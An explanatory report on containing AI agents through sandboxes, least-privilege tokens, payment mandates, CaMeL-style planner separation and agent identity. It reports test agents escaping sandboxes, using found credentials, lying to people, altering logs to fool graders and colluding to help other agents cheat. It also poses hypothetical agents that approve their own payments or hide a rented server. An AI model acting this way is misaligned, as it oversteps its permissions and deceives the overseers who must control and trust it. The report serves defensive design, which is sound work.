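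To prevent the incident, AISI would have had to close the connection or restrict where it led; a stronger virtual machine would not have helped.

Google and Meta have disclosed similar episodes. Johnson reported that many researchers at the leading AI companies think hundreds or thousands more may have occurred over the summer. Anthropic's search of its own records gives some reason to doubt the higher figures, at least for serious cases. However, the search covered only one company, and an AI model did most of the reading.

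### How much these agents reveal about deceptive ones

All of these agents were trying to do well on a test, so they count as overreaching agents. Their motive hardly matters for judging what a sandbox must withstand, because a flaw that lets out an agent looking for test answers would also let out one looking for a server to copy itself to.

The evidence on concealment is more mixed. In its four cases, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight, and no goal beyond the assigned task. But it also found that Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. An examination of the model's internal workings weakly suggested that it was less sure it was in a simulation than it claimed.

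OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the automated graders. The models were quite open about this in their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts, and OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to mislead human reviewers. In METR's study, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their records, and about 7% falsified small parts of them. Whenever the agents gave a reason, it was likewise to fool the scorer.

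The agent in AISI's test went further, because it lied to people. It still did so for the sake of its task.

One of METR's findings is harder to classify as overreach. Some agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to gather information that would help the other agents cheat. An agent that was merely overreaching would have stuck to its own task, but these agents put a shared goal first. That goal was only to pass a test, which is far from seeking power, but it's a reason not to assume that agents will always limit themselves to the goals of their assigned tasks.

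The agents in all these cases were impatient. Those at OpenAI sent so much traffic through the store that it crashed, and the one at AISI set off an alarm by using a network known for hiding where traffic comes from. A deceptive agent that found the same flaws might leave them alone for months, so it would probably be harder to contain than these incidents suggest.

They also overstate how often an ordinary agent would try to get out, since these models were told to hack something and ran without their usual safeguards. In a test OpenAI designed afterwards, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions used in its products. This is encouraging evidence about overreach but weaker evidence about deception, because instructions only work on a model that follows them.

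### A sandbox for a skilled occupant

The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October begin with ten technical controls. The most important is that developers should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A sandbox for a capable agent has to stop something that studies it, tries one approach after another and can draw on the skills of a very good hacker, while one built for suspicious email attachments has to stop a program that carries out a fixed plan.

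OpenAI has drawn the same conclusion. Its new design accounts for the possibility that an agent has already compromised any one program, supporting service or machine. High-risk code must run in virtual machines behind two separate sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one at the group of machines it belongs to. Further controls are meant to stop an agent from changing its own network limits.

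Sandbox layers have to be independent, and OpenAI's old ones were not. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that had taken over its virtual machine, but the agent could still get out through the shared store. OpenAI has since removed the store from that research environment and is isolating, restricting or replacing other services that agents can reach.

NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend single-use infrastructure (machines that the operator sets up for one task and then destroys) and limiting communication between agents to intended channels. The summer's events show why. On 19 July, agents built on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator control. At AISI, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left for them on a public website. Destroying the machine after each task would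 have removed what agents left inside the sandbox, but not what they left on the open internet.

Another control is aimed more directly at agents that seek power. The agencies ask developers to find and restrict the ways an agent could persist beyond its task, especially by copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or running a model where nobody is monitoring it. They recommend a strict allowlist for network access where possible, and a monitored gateway for any necessary traffic. They also call for least privilege and ordinary good engineering.

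The agencies want instructions to state the scope of the task and any restrictions. Anthropic adds that limits should be phrased as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than facts ("You do not have internet access"), because the factual version becomes false if someone misconfigures the sandbox. Clear orders should prevent some overreach, but an operator can't count on a deceptive agent to obey them. In case an agent ignores its limits, the agencies recommend a written policy with automatic enforcement and a quick way to block or stop the agent.

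The ten controls also include testing. NIST, NSA and CISA say that both people and AI systems should attack the safeguards before anyone relies on them, but that AI systems should take part only where a stray action couldn't harm critical systems. Anthropic asks its outside testers to have the model try to escape under close human supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. If the model succeeds, it should stop and report the escape.

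Having a model try to escape its own sandbox is a sensible way to find flaws, but a deceptive model could find one and not report it. A failed attempt by the model under test is therefore much weaker evidence than a reported escape, which proves that the sandbox is weak. Attempts by people and unrelated models are better evidence.

Anthropic also wants testers to check that their sandboxes are closed before every evaluation, and that the tasks can be solved. An impossible task gives an overreaching agent a reason to look for a way out of the sandbox, so removing such tasks should reduce escape attempts. Removing them wouldn't affect an agent that would try to escape whatever the task.

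There is little evidence yet on how well the rebuilt sandboxes perform. Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of the company's sandboxes to reach outside systems. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though none caused external harm. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the company's own automated review and from models that may not have been trying very hard.

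### Useful agents need connections

A sealed agent can't do much, which is the obvious objection to sandboxing. OpenAI connected its agents to the software store because programming without packages is slow and often impossible, and AISI allowed internet access because a test without it would have been less realistic. Customers want connections even more. The cloud computer behind each of OpenAI's Dots is a kind of sandbox, but a Dot that couldn't reach its owner's email or any shops would have no purpose.

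How much network access an agent needs depends on its job. An agent that analyses a spreadsheet or fixes a bug can work with none, provided somebody installs its tools beforehand. An agent that mainly reads can use stored copies of web pages. OpenAI now bars its high-risk research agents from the internet and lets them use stored pages only for specific jobs that require them. An agent that deals with the outside world, such as one that pays suppliers, needs some open connections, and the sandbox can't block bad payments without also blocking good ones.

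Even so, three open connections are much easier to defend than an open internet. The firm can set separate rules for each, for example by letting the agent email only existing suppliers and the firm's own staff. Every new connection weakens the sandbox a little, and an approved service can turn out to lead somewhere else, as OpenAI's store did. The danger probably grows gradually, as people add connections for good reasons and nobody removes the old ones.

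### Proofs and settings

If agents escape sandboxes by finding flaws in software, software with fewer flaws should hold them longer. Ordinary testing runs a program on many inputs but can miss one that causes an error. A formal proof covers every input within a stated range, and a computer can check each step. Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software.

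Formal verification is quickly becoming practical for more software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in work with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The skills that could help an agent break out of a sandbox can therefore also help defenders strengthen the sandbox before they put an agent in it.

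The proofs show that a program won't crash or misuse its memory under certain conditions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists their main limits: they cover particular entry points into the libraries and inputs under 64 megabytes, and they assume a simplified model of the computer. A program can avoid both faults and still grant a request it should refuse, which is roughly what OpenAI's store did in June when it gave agents administrator rights. Ruling that out requires a further proof that the program follows the correct rules about who may do what, and someone has to write those rules first. Sandboxes also depend on operating systems and virtual machine software that are far larger than a typical library.

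Proofs of this kind would not have prevented Anthropic's four incidents or AISI's, because the internet connection would have been open even if every program in those tests had been flawless. An automatic check before each run is a better remedy for a wrong setting, and it is available now. For a deliberate decision like AISI's, the remedy is to require a justification each time, as AISI now does.

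### The payments agent in a sandbox

Suppose the firm puts its payments agent in a rebuilt sandbox, with connections only to the mailbox, the order records and the bank.

The accounts manager's fraud still succeeds, because the forged invoice arrives through the mailbox and the money leaves through the bank, and the firm has approved both. The sandbox would matter only if the manager told the agent to do something outside its usual work, such as attacking another company's website.

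Sandboxing partly protects against an attacker who hijacks the agent. A false notice about a supplier's new bank details can still divert a payment, because the payment goes through the agent's approved connection to the bank. But the attacker can't make the agent download hacking tools or upload the firm's files to an unapproved website, and limits on outgoing email block another way of getting the files out.

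The sandbox stops the overreaching agent if the firm has built it with some care. To approve the $60,000 invoice, the agent needed both the shared folder that held the director's login and the page where the director approves payments, and neither is among its three connections. An ordinary container might have been enough to stop this agent, but perhaps not a model as skilled and persistent as the one OpenAI was testing.

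The deceptive agent loses most of what it had gathered. It can't reach a hosting company's website to rent a server, and any logins saved on its machine disappear when the firm destroys the machine after each batch of payments. But during the eight months it has, somebody might open a connection for maintenance and forget to close it, or a new software flaw might be discovered, so the firm has to check the settings before every run and keep its software up to date.

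Sandboxing can therefore also constrain future misaligned agents if it is rebuilt. It works even if the agent doesn't cooperate, doesn't fear punishment and shows no visible sign of bad intent. Older designs were inadequate against capable opponents and against many copies sharing one service, but independent layers and single-use machines address both weaknesses. The agent can still act through connections that the firm has to leave open. For example, if a hosting company were already one of the firm's suppliers, the agent could order a server by email and pay the invoice through the bank, and the sandbox would let both messages through.

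## Permissions, transaction limits and reversible actions

A sandbox can't distinguish good payments from bad ones, so the firm also has to limit what the agent may do over the connections that remain open.

### Least privilege in practice

The crudest way to give an agent access is to hand it a person's password, which lets it do everything that person can for as long as the password works. An access token gives much narrower access. It is a string of characters that a service issues to a program, and the service checks what the token permits before carrying out each request. Each morning, the payments agent might get a token that lets it read invoices and submit one batch of payments, and that expires at six in the evening. A copy kept by the agent or stolen by an outsider would be useless the next day.

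CISA and its partner agencies advise against giving agents broad or unrestricted access. A Korean lawyer's column, 이 (2026), *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, turns that advice into practical rules by separating permission to view from permission to change, and permission to draft from permission to send. A tool that summarises documents needs neither the whole customer database nor the ability to send files to arbitrary addresses. The column also warns against connecting an administrator's account just for convenience.

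The firm can then cap each payment and each day's total, and restrict payments to a list of approved payees whose account numbers the agent cannot edit. It can also require a second person to approve payments above a threshold. The bank can hold a payment for a day before the money leaves. All of these safeguards have to run in software that the agent doesn't control.

A specific instruction, such as "pay invoices 1041 to 1060", is also safer than an open-ended one, such as "deal with whatever is in the inbox". *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attempts to hijack agents, sorted banking tasks by how much discretion the user gave the agent. With an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and no defences, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open and 13.9% when the user specified the task fully. The groups were small, but the pattern mostly held in other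 kinds of task.

### From a signed mandate to a purchase

Payment companies are now building such limits into the payment itself. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and gave it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes open standards for secure login, in April 2026. According to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, the move keeps AP2 independent of any one platform.

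AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records that nobody can alter without spoiling the signature. The unofficial guide agentpaymentsprotocol.eu describes a checkout mandate, which records the items and details that the agent and the merchant have agreed, and notes that version 0.2 added payments with no human present. Suppose a user wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale. In outline, the purchase works like this:

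1. The user sets the terms, say two tickets for no more than $200 in total, and signs them.
2. The agent finds the tickets and settles the details with the seller.
3. A checkout mandate records exactly what the agent is buying, and a payment mandate authorises the charge.
4. The seller and the payment provider check the signatures and compare the purchase with the user's terms. If the tickets cost $230, the check fails.
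5. The signed records remain as evidence in case of a dispute.

Mastercard developed a companion scheme, Verifiable Intent, with Google and introduced it in March 2026. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reports that the scheme creates what Mastercard calls a tamper-proof log of agent actions that the user authorised. Mastercard completed agent-led business transactions in Australia and New Zealand in April 2026, according to DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance*. A FIDO Alliance payments group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is still drafting specifications for a common standard, based on technical contributions from Google and Mastercard.

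A mandate works equally well against a hijacker who wants the agent to buy something else and an agent that wants to do so for its own reasons, because either purchase falls outside the user's terms and fails the check. How well it works depends heavily on how narrowly the user sets those terms. A mandate for "office supplies up to $500 a month" still allows many bad purchases. Checking purchases against one user's terms also doesn't show what thousands of other users' agents are doing.

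### How small payments add up

Consider an invented example. One model runs 1,000 agents for various customers, and each agent has a daily cap of $200. The most they could move in 30 days is:

1,000 agents × $200 × 30 days = $6,000,000

No agent would have exceeded its cap, and no single customer would have lost more than $6,000. An outside attacker would have to hijack all 1,000 agents to get the full sum, but a flaw in the shared model could affect them all at once. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so cooperation on this scale is plausible. However, those agents had a message board, which customers' agents usually lack.

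The total changes greatly if the cap applies to something other than the agent. The caps below are also invented, and each of the last three applies in addition to the $200 limit.

| Where the cap applies | Cap | Most that can move in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent | $200 a day | $6,000,000 |
| Each payee | $5,000 a day from all agents together | $150,000 to any one payee |
| Each operator | $1,000 a day | $30,000 if one operator runs every agent; $6,000,000 if 1,000 operators run one each |
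| The model as a whole | $20,000 a day | $600,000 |

With the payee cap, the agents would need 40 different payees to move the full $6 million, and banks check the identity of anyone who opens an account. The same cap would be too low for a large online shop, so it would have to apply mainly to new payees and rise as they built up a history, which a patient agent could wait for. The firm also sees only its own payments, so the payee's bank or the payment network would have to impose the cap. Reid and colleagues describe this as a general pattern, in which controls become harder for an organisation to impose as its agents deal with other organisations.

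An operator cap is easy to run and suits a firm with many agents. It adds nothing where each customer has one.

Only a cap on total spending by all agents running on a model directly targets a flaw that every copy shares, and it is the hardest cap to build. Nobody sees every payment those agents make. The cap would also have to leave room for honest use. If ten million honest agents each spent $20 a day, it would have to be at least $200 million a day, which would barely constrain 1,000 bad agents. A lower cap would let one reckless operator use up everyone else's allowance. A temporary brake on sudden surges in spending seems more workable than a fixed limit.

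Banks have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. In the US they must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers avoid the report by making several deposits just below that amount, a practice known as structuring. Congress made structuring a crime even when the money was obtained legally. Banks must also add up the cash transactions they know one person has made in a day and report the total if it exceeds $10,000.

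Adding up transactions doesn't rely on fear of punishment, as the criminal penalty does, so it should work on agents as well. The payments agent could split the $60,000 invoice into four payments of $15,000, each below the $20,000 threshold for the finance director's approval. Splitting the invoice this way wouldn't avoid approval if the threshold applied to the total the firm pays that supplier in a month. Totals matter more with agents than with people, because a launderer has to find couriers, pay them and hope they keep quiet, whereas another copy of an agent costs very little.

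### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist* (Betz, 2026) reports that Binance found the hackers had used a fake job interview and one of the company's internal AI tools. The breach began in June and spread through September and October, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), and the theft itself took minutes.

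The attackers first used the AI tool on 20 October, to help them reach two more engineers' computers, according to Ori Segal, the head of a security company, in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Segal considers the tool the only new element in the attack and thinks every other step, including reused logins and an "over-broad deployment permission", was a classic one that needed no AI.

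This is another case of the confused deputy problem, in which outsiders with little authority used a trusted tool against the company that had given it access. Public accounts don't establish exactly what the tool was allowed to do, so the theft is weak evidence about how easily outsiders can turn agents against a company. It is better evidence about permissions, because if a tool's access helps an intruder move from one engineer's computer to another's, a misaligned agent with the same access could make that move without an intruder. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials connected with the affected engineers.

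A withdrawal cap would have helped only if the attackers couldn't tamper with it. According to the Korean column, Binance initially said the attack had exploited gaps in the system for approving transactions. A limit inside that system might have been compromised too.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

Hijacking works because a model receives its instructions and its reading material together. CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, separates them by splitting the agent in two. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed it in 2025, building on an idea of the programmer Simon Willison. For the payments agent it would work as follows:

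1. A planning model reads the director's instruction and a description of the available tools, but none of the invoices. It writes a short program: fetch the invoices, extract the amounts, compare them with the orders, pay.
2. A second, quarantined model reads the invoices. It has no tools and can only answer the program's questions, such as what amount an invoice states.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with where it came from.
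4. Before every use of a tool, the same software checks the labels against the firm's policies. One policy might be that the account number for a payment must come from the supplier register and never from an invoice.

If an invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the supplier list to a stranger, the email isn't sent, because the planning model never receives the instruction and the quarantined model can't send email. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that planted text can only change the value of a variable in the plan.

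The false notice about a supplier's new bank details only has to change an account number to succeed, so the labels and policies matter as much as the split. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses computer-checked proofs to compare simplified versions of the design. Without labels, private notes could still end up in an email that the plan was already going to send. With labels and a policy, the software blocked the email however the quarantined model behaved, although an attacker who could read the contents of refused requests might still learn something.

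In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents in which one agent assigns work to several specialists. They ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models, covering office work, banking, messaging and travel. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attacks that adapt to the model might do better. They ran CaMeL without any policies, so these figures measure only the effect of separating planning from reading.

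All the remaining successful attacks happened where one agent passed work to another. The first agent put untrusted text into its request, and the second treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. When the researchers sent instructions and data between agents through separate channels, no attack succeeded.

The protection makes agents somewhat less useful, because the planning model has to write its program before seeing the data. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share that agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Adding the separate channels reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. If stronger models continue to lose less, the design will reduce usefulness less as models improve.

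### If the planner is the problem

CaMeL assumes that the planning model is on the operator's side. If that model is misaligned, it can write a harmful step into the program, even though CaMeL keeps untrusted data away from it. CaMeL also trusts the user's first message, as Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, so if an accounts manager orders a fraudulent payment, the planning model will faithfully write a plan for making it.

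The policies still apply, however, because the software checks every payment in the same way whoever wrote the plan. If a planning model tried to rent a server, the payment would be blocked because the hosting company was not in the supplier register. The plan is also a program written before any step is carried out, so people and other software can inspect it first. That should be easy for a page of payment steps but much harder for a week of programming work.

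Using a planning model that fixes its program in advance and never reads the shared folder's contents also helps against agents that overreach. The agent that approved its own $60,000 payment came across the director's login while it was working. A planning model of this kind couldn't act on such a discovery. It would have to include a search for logins in its program from the start, which would be far more conspicuous.

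Someone also has to write the policies. A person can do this in an afternoon for a payments agent, which has perhaps a dozen tools. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate an ordinary computer screen, and concludes that people could not set all the policies there by hand and would need a specially trained model. If that model were related to the planning model, the two might share a flaw.

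### What can be undone

Limits will sometimes fail, and Chan and colleagues' rollbacks are meant for those cases. To undo an action, a firm needs a record of it and a way to reverse it, and someone has to notice the problem while the action can still be reversed.

Many of an agent's actions meet the first two conditions. A bank can cancel a payment it is still holding, a card company can reverse a disputed charge, and a document system can restore yesterday's version of a file. Other actions are final. Nobody can take back an email once someone has read it, or make a password secret again once it is public. The Australian assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list could not put that person back.

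Cryptocurrency falls in between. FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026), an early account of the Binance theft, reports that Tether and Circle froze about $2.4 billion within two hours, a little under two-fifths of the $6.3 billion. They could do so because they issue stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of a currency, and kept the power to block them. No company has that power over coins such as ether, and the thieves kept those.

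The third condition, noticing in time, is usually the hardest. If the bank holds payments for a day, the finance director can land, see the $60,000 payment and stop it. But a supplier whose money went to an outsider may not complain for a month. The deceptive agent's server went unnoticed for eight months, too long for any bank to reverse the rent payments. Reversibility is therefore better suited to agents that overreach, since they tend not to hide what they have done.

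The firm should also prevent the agent from triggering rollbacks. Otherwise, the agent might cancel payments that suppliers had relied on, or restore permissions that the firm had since tightened.

Tallam and Miller, who work for a security startup, use reversibility to decide how much checking an action needs. Under their scheme, an agent can read unrestricted information after a basic check. Changes within the user's own files need a quick confirmation if they involve untrusted data. Wire transfers and other irreversible actions need full checks and a stronger form of approval.

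### Approval by habit

Their scheme is partly meant to reduce what they call prompt fatigue, where people who see too many warnings start approving them without reading. A director who gets three requests a day will probably read each one, but at 300 a day approval becomes a reflex. A firm that asks for approval of everything may therefore end up with less real oversight than one that asks rarely.

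Even a careful person can approve a harmful transaction if the screen misdescribes it. In February 2025, thieves took $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit after altering an interface so that the theft looked like a legitimate transaction, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. A deceptive agent wouldn't need to alter any software if it wrote the summary that the director reads before approving. It could describe the server rent as "annual accounting software", and the director might approve the payment.

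The director should therefore see the original order and the payee, account and amount as the bank has them, and treat the agent's explanation as a comment. The firm can also submit an occasional fake invoice to check whether anyone rejects it. Neither measure costs much, and both would also improve approvals of payments that human staff prepare.

### Unguarded routes and power without money

All these limits depend on an intermediary, such as a bank, that can refuse a transaction, and some routes have none. OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026) describes software that lets agents make real transactions on more than 25 blockchains, under rules that users define. Binance launched a service in August 2026 that lets agents trade on customers' accounts. It had no built-in loss limits and relied on whatever limits customers set, according to OECD's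 *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade Without Built-In Loss Limits* (2026).

Even a transaction limit set by the user constrains an agent if the service enforces it, but an agent that controls its own wallet has no such limit. The practical defence is to keep money from reaching that wallet. A list of approved payees at the firm's bank does this quite well, but it doesn't stop the agent from earning money elsewhere, for example by selling work online under an invented name.

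An agent can also gain power without spending money, by collecting logins, copying itself or winning colleagues' trust, and a spending cap prevents none of these. Expiring tokens stop many hoarded logins from working, and narrow permissions can keep an agent away from the files it would need to copy itself. But if the director comes to rely on the agent's advice about which suppliers to use, the agent influences how the firm spends its money in a way that no permission system records.

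### What the limits do in each case

The accounts manager's forged invoice fails if someone else controls the list of approved payees, because the invented supplier will never be added. If the manager controls the list, the fraud probably succeeds, and CaMeL would help carry it out. Firms separated these duties long before they had agents.

These limits work as designed against hijackers. A false notice that a supplier's account number has changed fails if account numbers come only from the supplier register and staff phone the supplier on a known number before changing a number there. CaMeL blocks most attempts to give the agent new instructions.

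The overreaching agent can't approve the $60,000 payment, because its token doesn't open the shared folder and its own access doesn't include the director's approvals. It also can't split the invoice to avoid the limit if the threshold applies to the supplier's monthly total. Least privilege therefore constrains this agent without any changes. Transaction limits also constrain it if they are redesigned to count totals across payments and, where many agents are involved, across agents.

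If logins expire each evening, a deceptive agent can't save them for later. If it can pay only approved payees, it can't rent a server from any other company, however low the price. When the hosting company is already an approved supplier, the firm also needs to require that every payment match an order placed by a person. The agent would then have to persuade someone to place the order. Human approval will constrain future misaligned agents only if it is redesigned so that approvers rely on evidence the agent didn't write. Reversible payments offer little protection against an agent prepared to wait until they can no longer be reversed.

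## Agent identity

Permissions and spending caps work only if the bank knows who is making each request. An agent that logs in as the finance director gets the director's permissions, even if the firm has tightly limited the agent's own permissions.

Discussions of agent identity often conflate authentication, identity binding and agent IDs. Authentication checks that a request comes from the same source as earlier ones, usually by checking that the sender holds the same secret key. Identity binding establishes which legal person is responsible for the agent. An agent ID uniquely identifies one running instance of an agent. Chan and colleagues describe an instance as the model together with the tools, memory and history it has for a particular user.

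Suppose the bank receives an order from the payments agent. Authentication shows that the order came from the holder of a key the bank has seen before. Identity binding shows that the firm is responsible for that key. The agent ID shows that the order came from run 4471, which began at nine on Tuesday morning and started two sub-agents to read invoices.

A system can provide one of these without the others. Anyone can check that the same cryptocurrency wallet signed two transactions without learning who owns it. If a firm gives all its agents one password, outsiders know which firm to blame, but the firm can't tell which agent acted. Even when the name is correct, it may be unclear who was at fault. Chan and colleagues compare identity binding to a car's number plate, and note that an employee who uses an agent, a manager who reviews its work and their employer might each bear some responsibility.

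### How a bank checks a signed request

A digital signature depends on two mathematically related numbers. The private key creates signatures, and the public key lets anyone check them without being able to create one. For the payments agent, the process could work like this:

1. When the firm starts the agent, its identity service assigns an agent ID and creates a pair of keys. Software outside the model holds the private key.
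2. The identity service issues a token that states the agent's ID, the firm's name, the public key, what the agent may do and when the token expires. The service signs the token with its own private key.
3. When the agent wants to pay an invoice, the software adds the time and a number it will never reuse to the order, then signs the whole message with the agent's private key.
4. The bank checks the identity service's signature, which shows that nobody has altered the token. It also checks that the token hasn't expired and that the firm hasn't cancelled it.
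5. The bank uses the public key in the token to check the signature on the order. If someone has changed the account number along the way, this check fails. The unused number shows that the order isn't a copy of an old one.
6. The bank compares the order with the agent's permissions, makes the payment and records the agent's ID beside it.

None of these steps tests whether the payment is a good idea. An order from a hijacked agent would pass all of them.

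Many systems leave out the agent's own signature and accept any request with a valid token. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that such "bearer" tokens work for anyone who gets hold of one, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Requiring the sender to prove possession of a private key makes a stolen token far less useful. This helps against misaligned agents as well as thieves, provided the agent can't read the private key. A security chip can sign messages without releasing the key.

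### Where the standards stand

In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* asked how organisations might identify agents and what information an agent's identity should include. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

In its August post, which drew on those comments, NIST observed that people commonly share their own passwords with agents, making it hard to establish afterwards who did what. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. Companies can already do much of this with existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, which lets a service grant a program limited access without a password. NIST followed this on 27 October with another post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity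 Management Systems* (2026).

According to CyberScoop, the guidance that six cybersecurity agencies published in May also calls for a verified, cryptographically secured identity for each agent, short-lived credentials, and encryption of all communication with other agents and services. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that someone who steals a trusted agent's key can look like that agent to monitoring software, which may not detect anything until the behaviour becomes clearly abnormal.

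Most of this concerns agents that an organisation runs itself. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that NIST's project doesn't aim to manage access for outside agents from untrusted sources, though later versions might. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quotes intelligence official Doug Cossa as saying that US agencies have no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

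*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, a worldwide registry of agents. It is one person's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft has no official standing and expires on 16 October 2026. Competing companies would register agents under common rules, as they now do with internet domain names. A registrar would check a key held in an agent's hardware and issue signed tokens that any service could verify. At the highest level of trust, each identity would need its own security chip, so a fraudster who wanted 1,000 identities would have to buy 1,000 chips. Agents without such hardware could still register at the lowest level.

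The draft is strong on authentication but weak on the other two parts of identity. It allows for human operators but doesn't require them, so a registered agent might have nobody accountable for it. A chip also identifies a machine better than it identifies an agent, since many instances can run on the same hardware. The cost of chips would be a smaller obstacle to an agent inside an AI company's data centre, where thousands of machines are already available.

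### Why a name deters people

Identity binding discourages wrongdoing by making it more likely that someone will trace the act to the person responsible. In a simple model, a person who weighs only costs and benefits will refrain if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain

Suppose the accounts manager's forged invoice is worth $45,000, and the manager considers dismissal and prison as bad as losing $450,000. If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected penalty is $22,500, so the fraud is worth attempting. It stops being worthwhile once the chance exceeds 10%. If the firm records who gave the agent each instruction, the chance might rise to 30%, making the expected penalty $135,000.

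Identity binding also makes it harder to return after losing an account. An anonymous fraudster can open a new account when a company closes the old one, or run a hundred at once. Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack.

### When the penalty falls on someone else

For an agent that doesn't care about punishment, the penalty in this calculation is zero, so even certain detection wouldn't deter it.

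A deceptive agent with long-term aims would have something to lose, because a firm that caught it would probably shut it down. But the threat of shutdown might make it hide more carefully, and losing one instance might matter little if other copies shared its aims. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to help others cheat, which is a reason to doubt that threatening one instance would restrain the rest.

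The penalty can still change what the operator or developer spends on prevention. Suppose a firm's agent has a 10% chance each year of doing $1 million of damage to other people, and the firm could reduce this to 2% by spending $30,000 a year on monitoring. If the victims can always trace the damage and recover the money, monitoring saves the firm an average of $80,000 a year in compensation. If they can trace it only one time in four, monitoring saves $20,000, less than it costs. Identity binding makes damage easier to trace, so it can make a safeguard worth buying even though the agent doesn't care about punishment.

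This incentive has limits. A firm with $200,000 in the bank can't pay for $1 million of damage. And if the fault lies in the model, the operator usually can't fix it, so victims also need a way to trace the harm to the developer.

Some governments are considering whether agents should be legally responsible for their own actions. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a bill before Argentina's Congress that would create companies owned by people but operated entirely by agents. Legal personhood would let someone sue such a company directly. However, Hadfield and colleagues note that existing law can hold people and companies responsible, and that owners might use the new status to shift liability onto an agent. Such a shift would weaken the incentive that makes identity binding useful here.

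### Stolen names, missing operators and shared keys

Identity records can mislead when an agent uses someone else's credentials. During the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's models used logins that others had left exposed to enter four accounts on four public services. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports that the models used one account to relay traffic and another for storage, and only read data in the other two. A service that identified visitors by those logins would have attributed the models' activity to the accounts' owners.

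The $60,000 payment would also leave a false record, because the agent used the finance director's login and the firm's records would show that the director had approved it. A physical security key would help, because the agent couldn't find one in a shared folder, but the agent might still ask for a login. NIST points out that a common standard for connecting agents to tools lets them request information from users during a task. The standard includes a warning against requesting sensitive information this way, but a deceptive agent has no reason to follow it.

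A different problem arises if the operator disappears, for example by going bankrupt while its agent is still running on a prepaid server. The records correctly name the operator, but nobody is left to punish or to turn the agent off. The best protection is a credential that stops working unless a person renews it. The hosting company also needs a contact and the right to stop the server if nobody replies. Drake's permanent identities would preserve the agent's history, but they wouldn't supply a new operator.

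When several agents share a credential, the records can't show which one acted. If 50 of OpenAI's agents had used one of the Hugging Face logins they shared, Hugging Face would have seen all their requests coming from one account. SecurityBrief UK reports that cancelling a shared login can also cut off staff and other software that depend on it, which gives a firm a reason to hesitate when it needs to act quickly.

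### Cutting off an agent and its sub-agents

Giving every agent instance its own credential lets the firm cancel one credential without disturbing the other instances. This is called revocation, and it works regardless of the agent's motives or willingness to stop, provided that services check whether a credential has been cancelled. If a bank checks only the expiry time, an agent with a one-hour credential could keep making payments for up to an hour after the firm cancels it. The bank should check the list of cancelled credentials before each payment.

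Revocation also has to reach any sub-agents. Suppose run 4471 starts one sub-agent to read invoices and another to compare them with orders, and the second starts three more. If the firm discovers that an outsider hijacked run 4471, it needs to find all five sub-agents and cancel their access. It can do so if each sub-agent's ID records which agent started it. NIST describes work on tokens that carry this kind of information along a chain of people and agents, and ensure that permissions shrink as one agent delegates to another.

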